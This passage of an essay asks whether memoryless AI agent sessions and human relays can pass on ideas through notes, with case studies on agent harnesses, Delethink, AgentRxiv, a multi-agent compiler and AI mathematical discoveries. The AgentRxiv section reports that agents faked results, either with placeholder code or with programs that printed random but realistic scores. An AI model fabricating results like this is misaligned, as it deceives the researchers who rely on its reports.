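Gnome sort is usually better but harder to explain, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. About one in eight people in the first generation, who worked alone, used it.

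Participants in later generations could each learn from up to three people in the generation before. In half the populations, they could see how well those people had scored before choosing among them. By the end, gnome sort was the leading method in eight of the ten populations where participants could see the scores, while the easier selection sort led in nine of the ten where they couldn't.

People did not reliably pick up the better method, and about two-thirds of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. The method survived because enough people chose to learn from those who had mastered it. Demonstrations conveyed the complex methods better than written descriptions did, which puts thinkers who can leave only notes at a disadvantage.

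Thompson and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons between a succession of short-lived workers and one worker with more time. They had another group of people work alone, each for as many rounds as four generations would have had. These people did worse than the populations that could choose which predecessors to copy, but better than the populations that could not.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how a group finds an idea than about how it keeps one. Some people discovered gnome sort by themselves in a single session, and the populations then preserved it. If a concept takes months to form, nobody in such a population would have it to pass on.

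Populations can also lose good ideas that go against their biases. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes chains of people working on a decision task where people have a known bias about which options to explore. The researchers added an algorithm with a different bias. Its solutions helped the people immediately after it, but the benefit disappeared in later generations. People copied the algorithm less often than they copied people who had done about equally well. Copies of one thinker would all have the same biases, so they might drop an unfamiliar idea in the same way.

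### Does conceptual research work like this?

In these experiments, people found out almost immediately how well an attempt had worked. They could make progress through small changes, or find a whole method in one session. When they could see each other's results, they knew what was worth copying. Without that information, the better sorting method usually lost out to the one that was easier to teach.

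Some research meets these conditions. The Polymath8 volunteers could check each change against their public bound, and proof checkers such as Lean give equally quick feedback on a formal proof. Even a small conceptual advance can show up in a score, as Polymath8's "epsilon trick" did.

Progress toward a larger change of representation is often hard to measure. Nobody could have given implosion a reliable score in its first two years, and even people solving small insight puzzles often can't tell when they are close. A chain of workers who always copy their most successful predecessor will tend to abandon an approach that looks unpromising for a long time before it works. A successor who judged Charles Darwin's notebook by its mistaken theory of monads would have had good reason to throw out the page with the branching tree, which Darwin kept.

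## Can a notes file stand in for a researcher's memory?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for instance by editing files and running programs. An agent that takes over a long project is in much the same position as someone who inherits Darwin's notebook, because each new session begins with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each one arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift.

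### Why every run starts as a newcomer

A language model's general knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model's work on a job doesn't change them. Everything particular to the job has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. A model can learn quickly within that window, and may pick up a new notation from a few examples, but this learning disappears when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can follow a conversation and recall old memories but can't form new ones.

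Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a million tokens can hold up to half an hour of an agent's computer work recorded as screenshots, and that ten billion would hold about eight months. Text and audio take up much less space, so 40 million tokens might be enough for several months. Larger windows don't entirely solve the problem, because, according to Anthropic, models gradually become less precise at finding and connecting information as the text gets longer.

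An AI run therefore fits the definition of a bounded thinker well, although it starts with all the skills the previous run started with.

### How a project outlives its workers

When a model's context window fills up, developers have two main options. In compaction, the model summarises the earlier part of the session and continues from the summary. In a reset, a new run starts with an empty window and the files the old run saved.

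Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough. When asked to build a copy of the Claude website from a one-line request, its model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next run, it had to guess what it had been doing. In later runs, it would see that many features worked and declare the job finished. Ought's volunteers had also tried to get as far as possible in one turn before they learned to work for their successors.

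Anthropic's solution works as follows:

1. The first run expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, and marks them all as failing. It also starts a progress file, and saves the code in Git, a system that keeps every earlier version.
2. Each later run reads the progress file, the recent version history and the feature list. It then starts the website and checks that the basics still work.
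3. The run chooses one unfinished feature, builds it and tries it out in a browser as a user would. Only then may it mark the feature as passing. It must not delete or rewrite anything on the list.
4. Before stopping, it saves the new version with a description of the changes and updates the progress file.

Anthropic did not know whether the method would work outside web development. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) tried something similar in cosmology, using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts the pattern of light left over from the Big Bang. Experts had spent months or years on comparable programs with fewer features. In a few days, Claude's program agreed with an established one to within 1 per cent, but the target was 0.1 per cent and the match was still too poor in some conditions.

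Claude kept a file of what Mishra-Sharma called "lab notes", recording how accurate the program was, which approaches had failed, and why. A typical entry would record that a method did not work for a certain set of equations, and what replaced it. Mishra-Sharma found that without such entries, later sessions repeat the same dead ends. Even with the notes, Claude lacked a cosmologist's expertise and spent hours on bugs that an expert would have spotted immediately.

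Newer models soon needed less of this support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context window filled up, a problem Anthropic called "context anxiety", and this made resets essential. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Anthropic could let one session continue with automatic summaries. Opus 4.6 then worked coherently for more than two hours without having the job divided into stages. Developers therefore let each session run longer once the models could handle it. This is mild evidence for the critics of short-lived thinkers, although avoiding resets also saves time and money.

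Even a well-written summary can leave out something a later step needs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is difficult to know in advance which details will matter, and that discarding the wrong ones can cause failures. Leo Szilard made a similar objection to secrecy on the Manhattan Project. To prevent permanent loss, Anthropic's system keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window, and the model can reread any part of it. But the model still needs some sign that the log contains something useful before it will look.

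In May 2026, Anthropic added a process called "dreaming". Between sessions, the system reviews earlier runs for repeated mistakes and successful methods, then reorganises the memory files. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents at Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, completed about six times as many tasks in Harvey's tests with dreaming. It does not give the starting completion rate, and its examples of what the agents remembered are practical tips about file types and tools.

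### Learning the saxophone from instructions

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that notes are a poor substitute for experience. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students. As soon as the first student makes a mistake, you send her away and write detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. You improve the instructions after each failure, but Patel thinks no student would learn to play this way.

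He had spent more than 100 hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it made good suggestions once he had rewritten them. When the session ended, it lost what it had learned about his taste. Even in programming, where he expected summaries to work best, Anthropic's coding agent would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

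These examples are not equally strong. A child who has never played the saxophone lacks a physical skill, but a model starts each session with everything it learned in training. The model is more like a professional saxophonist who has to learn what a new bandleader wants. Even a professional would probably learn faster by playing with the band than by reading about what the bandleader wants. The lost reason for the improvement is a smaller problem, because someone could have written it down in a sentence.

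Patel called the missing ability continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. His follow-up, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes future AI systems that can "copy and merge all their learnings". Such systems would be much less limited than the workers in HCH, because each could start with the experience of all the others.

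Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel cites, has a more fundamental objection, which is that training a model to imitate people who learn does not give it their ability to keep learning. A reader suggested that a model could leave itself notes, such as where to look first the next time it encounters a certain kind of bug. Byrnes did not think this was enough. He accepted that a model can in principle do anything through its context window, since it could follow the steps of any program written there, but he argued that it could do so without understanding what the program is doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made much the same objection to HCH.

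*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the opposite view. It treats saved notes as essentially the same as summaries, and predicts that they will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027 as models get better at writing and reading them. In one of its examples, the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a saved note when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it, so a successor also needs to judge when a note doesn't apply.

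Another reply to Patel was that agents in 2025 often failed at tasks people could do in a few hours, too short a time for on-the-job learning to matter much, so memory was not the main obstacle. Developers have since built much of what he found missing, including records of failed approaches and memories that agents can share. Most of these systems don't change the model's weights, but some researchers are trying to update them by training the model on its context while it works. NVIDIA explains the aim by pointing out that years after your first machine learning lecture, you won't remember the lecturer's first word, but the intuition you gained may still help you.

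### Ten pages of memory

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested how much a model loses when it forgets most of its own reasoning. They trained a small model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. One version could write up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning and see all of it. The other used a method called Delethink, which works in short chunks:

1. The model reads the problem and writes up to 8,000 tokens, about 20 textbook pages.
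2. The system deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred or so tokens, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens.
3. The model continues from there for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the system deletes the older text again.

After five chunks, the model has written up to 24,000 tokens (8,000 + 4 × 4,000), but has never had more than 8,000 of them in context at once.

The forgetful version matched or slightly outperformed the other on three mathematics competitions. A third version, which had to stop after 8,000 tokens, did 5.5 per cent worse. The extra chunks therefore helped, even though each began without most of the earlier work. When the researchers allowed more thinking than in training, the forgetful version kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the others stopped improving at about their training limits.

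It was also cheaper. A model normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its window, so T tokens need about T²/2 comparisons. With Delethink, each chunk needs about 32 million comparisons, including those for rereading the text carried over:

| Total reasoning | One long chain | Chunks of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 tokens | 288 million | 160 million |
| 96,000 tokens | 4,608 million | 736 million |

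The actual saving is smaller because a model does other work too. Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training a model to reason for an average of about 95,000 tokens would take one high-end chip 27 months with the usual method and 7 months with Delethink.

Accuracy fell as the chunks got shorter. It was slightly lower when chunks were 4,000 tokens long, with 2,000 carried over, than when they were 8,000, and clearly lower when they were 2,000. Two bigger models with no special training for the method did about as well as usual on 7-by-7 crosswords but worse on 14-by-14 ones. Words they had already found were no longer available to them unless they had copied those words into the text that was carried over.

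The system erased the model's stored internal calculations as well as its older text, so the model began the next chunk with only the last few pages of writing, which contained reasoning still in progress. This is some of the best evidence against the critics' premise that a thinker can't pass on a half-formed idea. Language models may be unusually well suited to passing on ideas this way because so much of their thinking is already in words.

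But these were school competition problems with known answers, and training on thousands of them taught the model to write text it could use in its next chunk. Aghajohari and colleagues accept that the method could never work for tasks that depend on details scattered through a long text. They suggest that reasoning is different because people and models tend to spell out the results they need and carry them forward. That may be less true of a researcher who has read hundreds of papers and doesn't yet know which matter.

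Other methods pass on a summary instead of the last few pages. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve one such method. A summary can preserve an important early point, but only if the model identifies it as important when writing the summary.

### Papers by agents, for agents

In *AgentRxiv* (2025), Schmidgall and Moor tested whether agents do better when they can read earlier agents' work. Their "laboratory" was a group of language-model agents that read papers, planned experiments, wrote code and reported the results. Its task was to find better ways to prompt a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 mathematics problems. Before each new project, the laboratory read five papers by earlier agents and five by people. It produced 40 papers, which on average took about an hour and 20 minutes and cost about $3 each.

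In the comparison condition, the laboratory could read only the papers by people. Its results stopped improving much after about ten papers:

| Arrangement | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no special method | 70.2% | |
| One laboratory, without earlier agents' papers | 73.8% | Not reported |
| One laboratory, with earlier agents' papers | 78.2% | $92 |
| Three laboratories sharing papers | 79.8% | $280 |

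The shared papers raised the best score by 4.4 percentage points, or 22 problems out of 500. The agents often combined or revised earlier methods without anyone telling them to. Their best method had the model try several lines of reasoning and combine the answers according to its confidence in each. This method also helped on tests in medicine and other subjects, so its benefit was not limited to these 500 problems.

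Adding two more laboratories tripled the cost but solved only eight more problems, partly because the laboratories sometimes duplicated each other's experiments. But the three laboratories reached 76.2 per cent sooner, after seven papers, whereas the single laboratory needed 23.

The experiment gives good evidence that written results can accumulate across runs with no memory, but little evidence of conceptual insight. After inspecting the papers, Schmidgall and Moor judged that even the better discoveries were mostly "perturbations of existing algorithms". The agents could also test any new method immediately by running it on the problems.

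Some of the papers reported false results. When code failed, the agents sometimes replaced the central part with a placeholder, or wrote a program that printed random but realistic scores. Schmidgall and Moor had to check the code and output by hand before they reported any figure. Without this check, successors in a relay could build on an invented result, with no memory of the experiment to make them suspicious.

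### Two thousand sessions on one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a much larger project from early 2026. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The work cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard collections.

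Each session began in an empty workspace, and the agent spent a significant part of the session finding out what was going on. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of what it had tried. Agents claimed tasks by putting a small file in a shared folder. They had no manager and no way to communicate other than these files.

This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, because each agent could choose a different test. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. All of them found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

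Carlini divided the task by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If Linux then worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agents could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

This was a small conceptual insight, since it turned one problem into many, and it came from a person who had followed the whole project. The agents had recorded their progress and failed attempts, but these notes had not led any of them to the idea. One episode can't show that they would never have found it. Agents that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem later that year did most of the dividing themselves, although they had a finished proof to divide.

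Carlini did not compare the team with one long run at the same cost. He did try earlier models, and Opus 4.5 could build a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Some of the improvement therefore came from better models rather than better notes. Compilers are also a well-understood technology. Chris Lattner, who has built several, reviewed the result and was generally impressed. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he concluded that AI now automates the implementation of software, which makes its design more important.

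### Notes that have to carry an idea

Most of the notes in these projects recorded facts and next steps, such as which features worked and which methods had failed. A later run could use them without seeing the problem as its predecessor had, and could check its progress with a test. Someone halfway to a new concept would have to write a different kind of note, perhaps explaining why the usual description of the problem seems wrong, or why an approach that keeps failing is still worth pursuing. The successor would have to trust this explanation without a score to confirm it.

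The AgentRxiv papers passed on ideas, but these were finished methods with results. Delethink passed on unfinished reasoning, but only for problems that a model could solve within a few dozen chunks.

One of Anthropic's experiments with website design came closer to a change of representation. One agent designed a site for a Dutch art museum, and another criticised each version. After nine rounds they had a polished but ordinary page. In the tenth, the designer abandoned it and presented the museum as a three-dimensional room, where visitors moved through doorways instead of scrolling. The engineer in charge had not seen this kind of "creative leap" from a single attempt. But it was one striking example among many runs, and the agent had instructions to change direction when a design wasn't working. The task also had no correct answer.

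Researchers can test the critics' premise about notes more cleanly on an AI than on people. Nobody could have copied Andrew Wiles after three years of work and left one copy with only his notes, but an experimenter can let one copy of a model continue with its full context while another starts from the notes file. Aghajohari and colleagues made a similar comparison on competition problems and found little difference. To learn about conceptual insight, researchers would have to make the comparison partway through a problem that needs a new concept, before the model has found one.

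## What do the mathematical discoveries made by AI show?

Most tests of notes files have used work that needs no new concept. But AI systems have found new ideas in mathematics, some on problems that people had failed to solve for decades. What we can learn about bounded thinkers from these discoveries depends on how long each system worked, what it knew at the start and what people did for it. The laboratories have disclosed only some of this information.

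### Small changes, automatically scored

FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2024, and AlphaEvolve, its more general successor from 2025, look a lot like crowds of bounded thinkers. Both search for a mathematical object, such as a large set of points with some property, by gradually improving a computer program that builds one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's loop:

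1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program.
2. The system takes earlier programs from an archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The best programs join the archive, and the loop begins again.

AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety, for example by evolving separate populations of programs, so that one early success doesn't take over.

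FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features with three options each. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. You can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, where the cards can have any number of features. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch's programs built larger cap sets than anyone had before. AlphaEvolve later improved methods for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers.

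Each call to the language model is very short-lived, but the next call starts from code that has already passed a test, so it doesn't have to rely on an earlier call's explanation of a half-formed idea.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. The system often came up with different search methods for different phases of a problem, so its model calls did more than adjust numbers. But AlphaEvolve suits problems where the aim is to build something that scores well on a numerical measure, and Georgiev and colleagues say it is not a general-purpose solver.

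Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but choosing what to score can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In those cases, people who followed the whole project did much of the work of representing the problem.

### Points one unit apart

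In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points in a plane. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, but you can do better by shrinking it. Five steps along a row take you a distance of 5, and so do three steps across and four up. Counting every direction, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 5. If you shrink the grid until that distance is 1, you get about 6n pairs. Erdős chose distances that occur in even more ways:

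| Arrangement | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|
| Points in a row | n − 1 |
| Square grid | about 2n |
| Grid shrunk so that 5 becomes 1 | about 6n |
| Erdős's best grid | n^(1 + C/log log n) |
| The AI's arrangement | at least n^(1 + δ), for infinitely many n |

C and δ are fixed positive numbers. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that every arrangement's advantage would shrink in the same way. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The result contradicts it because δ stays the same as n grows.

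The points of a grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many richer number systems of this kind, and the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one and let the distances grow. Will Sawin explains why this looks hopeless in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), where nine mathematicians examine the proof. Every system gives exactly Erdős's result again, so there is no reason to think the choice matters. The model's conceptual insight was to change the representation by keeping the prime numbers fixed and moving through an endless sequence of ever more complicated systems.

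OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and had not built it to search through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex, another AI tool, to improve the writing. So the idea and the work of carrying it out both came from a single run. The model wrote hundreds of pages of reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI published an abridged version but did not say how long the run took.

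Arul Shankar, one of the nine, found that the model spent most of this reasoning trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

People supplied the question and much of the mathematics. The proof depends on results that number theorists had published over several decades, and the model's paper did not cite all of them properly. The nine mathematicians then shortened and generalised the argument. Their simple version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin has since shown that 0.014 is possible.

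### How much of a hint would an expert have needed?

The nine did not entirely agree on how new the idea was. Shankar thought the proof showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom was impressed, but less so once he learned that the construction was a natural, though difficult, extension of Erdős's. He thought people had missed it because one good mathematician would have had to do several unlikely things:

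- spend a long time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed
- persist with other number systems
- know the right parts of number theory

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He considered using ever more complicated systems, but found the prospect "very scary" because it is hard to keep any intuition for what is happening. He suggested that AI may be able to explore such systems for longer without becoming overwhelmed. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group with the nine's expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they had spent studying this one, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

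Timothy Gowers proposed a way to measure how difficult an idea is. Suppose that k is the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct a proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. The difficulty is something like

2ᵏ + t

because an expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible ones. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try a sequence of growing number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers's impression was that the full list of hints would be fairly short, even allowing for how surprising some of them are. He thought the proof of a related Erdős conjecture, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need quite a bit longer a list, though he admitted that he was "speculating wildly".

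Christiano thought a group could replace creative insight with a search in which many people propose ideas and others evaluate them. By his measure, if each possible hint goes to a different expert, a 20-bit hint takes about a million experts, each working only for the time t. A 60-bit hint takes about a billion billion. Short-lived thinkers could therefore find ideas that are a small step from what experts know, if they are experts themselves.

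### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps can be undone locally, which means that if you know roughly where you started, the result tells you exactly where. The conjecture was that such a map can always be undone completely, so that two different starting points never give the same result. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

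(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

You can check by hand that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Another short calculation shows that the map has an inverse near every point.

Terence Tao explained the example on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He thought that brute force was very unlikely to find it. Roughly 1,300 quantities have to cancel out, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. His account, which rewrites an explanation that others had found, starts from multiplication. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is a linear factor times a quadratic in three different ways:

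- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

So you can't tell from the cubic alone which pair produced it. But if you know roughly where the linear factor's root is, you can tell which of the three it is. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not completely, as a counterexample requires. The rest of the argument turns the set of pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify that this works, but had no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

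*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. This leaves open how long Fable worked, how many runs contributed, how much Alpöge guided it, and where the insight came from. Fable may have started from something like the multiplication picture, or it may have found the formula by a cleverly restricted search, in which case the new representation came from the people who later explained the formula.

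### Three hours for each result

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before, though perhaps not a few runs in parallel. If the failures took as long as the successes, the whole effort took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each of the 372 problems.

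OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the attempts for only ten results. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It also said that one of the most striking results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, had not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues assume that this result took far more than three hours.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns equations that each give the difference between two unknown times on a clock with p hours. If all the equations can hold at once, you can guess one time and work out the rest. The conjecture says that if only 99 per cent can hold, finding times that satisfy even 1 per cent is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge range of other problems thought to have no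 fast method. The conjecture implies that, for many practical problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is also NP-hard.

Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, sent her first reactions to her husband, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough repetition that a few spot checks can reveal errors. By the end of October, she had studied the proof with Khot and others, and in an abstract reprinted by Planet Musings (2026) she described it as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is standard, so she had connected the idea to something her colleagues already knew.

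People were also making progress on related problems. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on them for seven years and, with two doctoral students, had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, using a new code of their own. They posted an unpolished 95-page paper in September after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The three-hour average may not apply to the Unique Games proof, but the run would still have been much shorter than seven years.

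Another October result would have been almost impossible for a system like AlphaEvolve to recognize by timing programs. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that every method needs about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even ignoring overheads. The idea matters because it breaks a supposed barrier, which you can see from the proof but hardly from a program's running time. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams credited an internal Anthropic model with the original proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened. We can't tell from this how long the model worked.

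### A short run is not an untaught thinker

A three-hour run is shorter than the one-day lives Yudkowsky imagined, but his agents knew only arithmetic when he asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimization. These models start each run knowing more of the mathematical literature than any person does. Because they learned it in training, every copy starts with most of the catching up already done.

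The unit distance proof is therefore strong evidence that an insight doesn't always require years of one mind's continuous attention. But it isn't evidence that thinkers who each understand little can assemble one, because a single run brought together the geometry, the number theory and the decision to doubt Erdős, and met all of Bloom's conditions by itself. Apart from its short working time, that run is close to what the critics say an insight requires.

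It also bears on Whewell's view that happy thoughts come only to prepared minds. The model got nearly all its preparation from what other people had written, so one person doesn't have to build it up over a career. But the model absorbed that writing through training, which changed its weights, not by reading a notes file at the start of a run. A tree of today's models would have a much easier task than a tree of Yudkowsky's agents, because every worker would already be an expert.

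The successes may also be a biased sample. We don't know whether the problems OpenAI's model failed to solve needed more time, better preparation or just more luck. Some work in 2026 took much longer. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year using Anthropic's models to develop an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had introduced for the equations of fluid flow. Progress was slow until the team reached a major result in August.

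### Solving problems and building theories

A mathematician can answer a famous question without creating concepts that help with the next one. In May, Daniel Litt wrote that a clever argument rarely solves a well-known problem without new theory, and that many mathematicians work on long programmes rather than single problems. Gowers had been relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He still expected AI to soon become good at building theories and formulating definitions.

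By October, counterexamples made up only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results, so they no longer explained most of AI's success. Mathematicians found both old and new ideas in the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer said he was stunned to see one of his own favourite techniques in two "deeply creative" solutions to very different problems. The paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods work together. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games proof contained several ingredients of independent interest. She could imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out.

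One test of a new concept is whether it helps with other problems, and some of these results already have. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function result, and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. These links show that AI work is building on AI work, but not whether one run read another's paper or people made the connection. People build on the results too. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), a paper on another of Erdős's problems, cites the nine mathematicians' account of the unit distance proof.

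Human readers may struggle to keep up with mathematics produced by AI. The physicist Matt Strassler complained in late October that most of OpenAI's papers were so long and technical that they seemed "pretty useless", and said AI would have to get much better at simplifying its arguments. Nicola Gigli, a mathematician who expects AI to do most research soon, argued that mathematicians' main contribution to society is human understanding. An anonymous early-career researcher disagreed that explanation would remain a human job, saying that even the ordinary version of GPT was very good at explaining proofs step by step.

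The Unique Games proof gives some support to each of them. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. She worked through it almost full-time with leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra, and about three weeks later she could explain the proof at a whiteboard in two hours.
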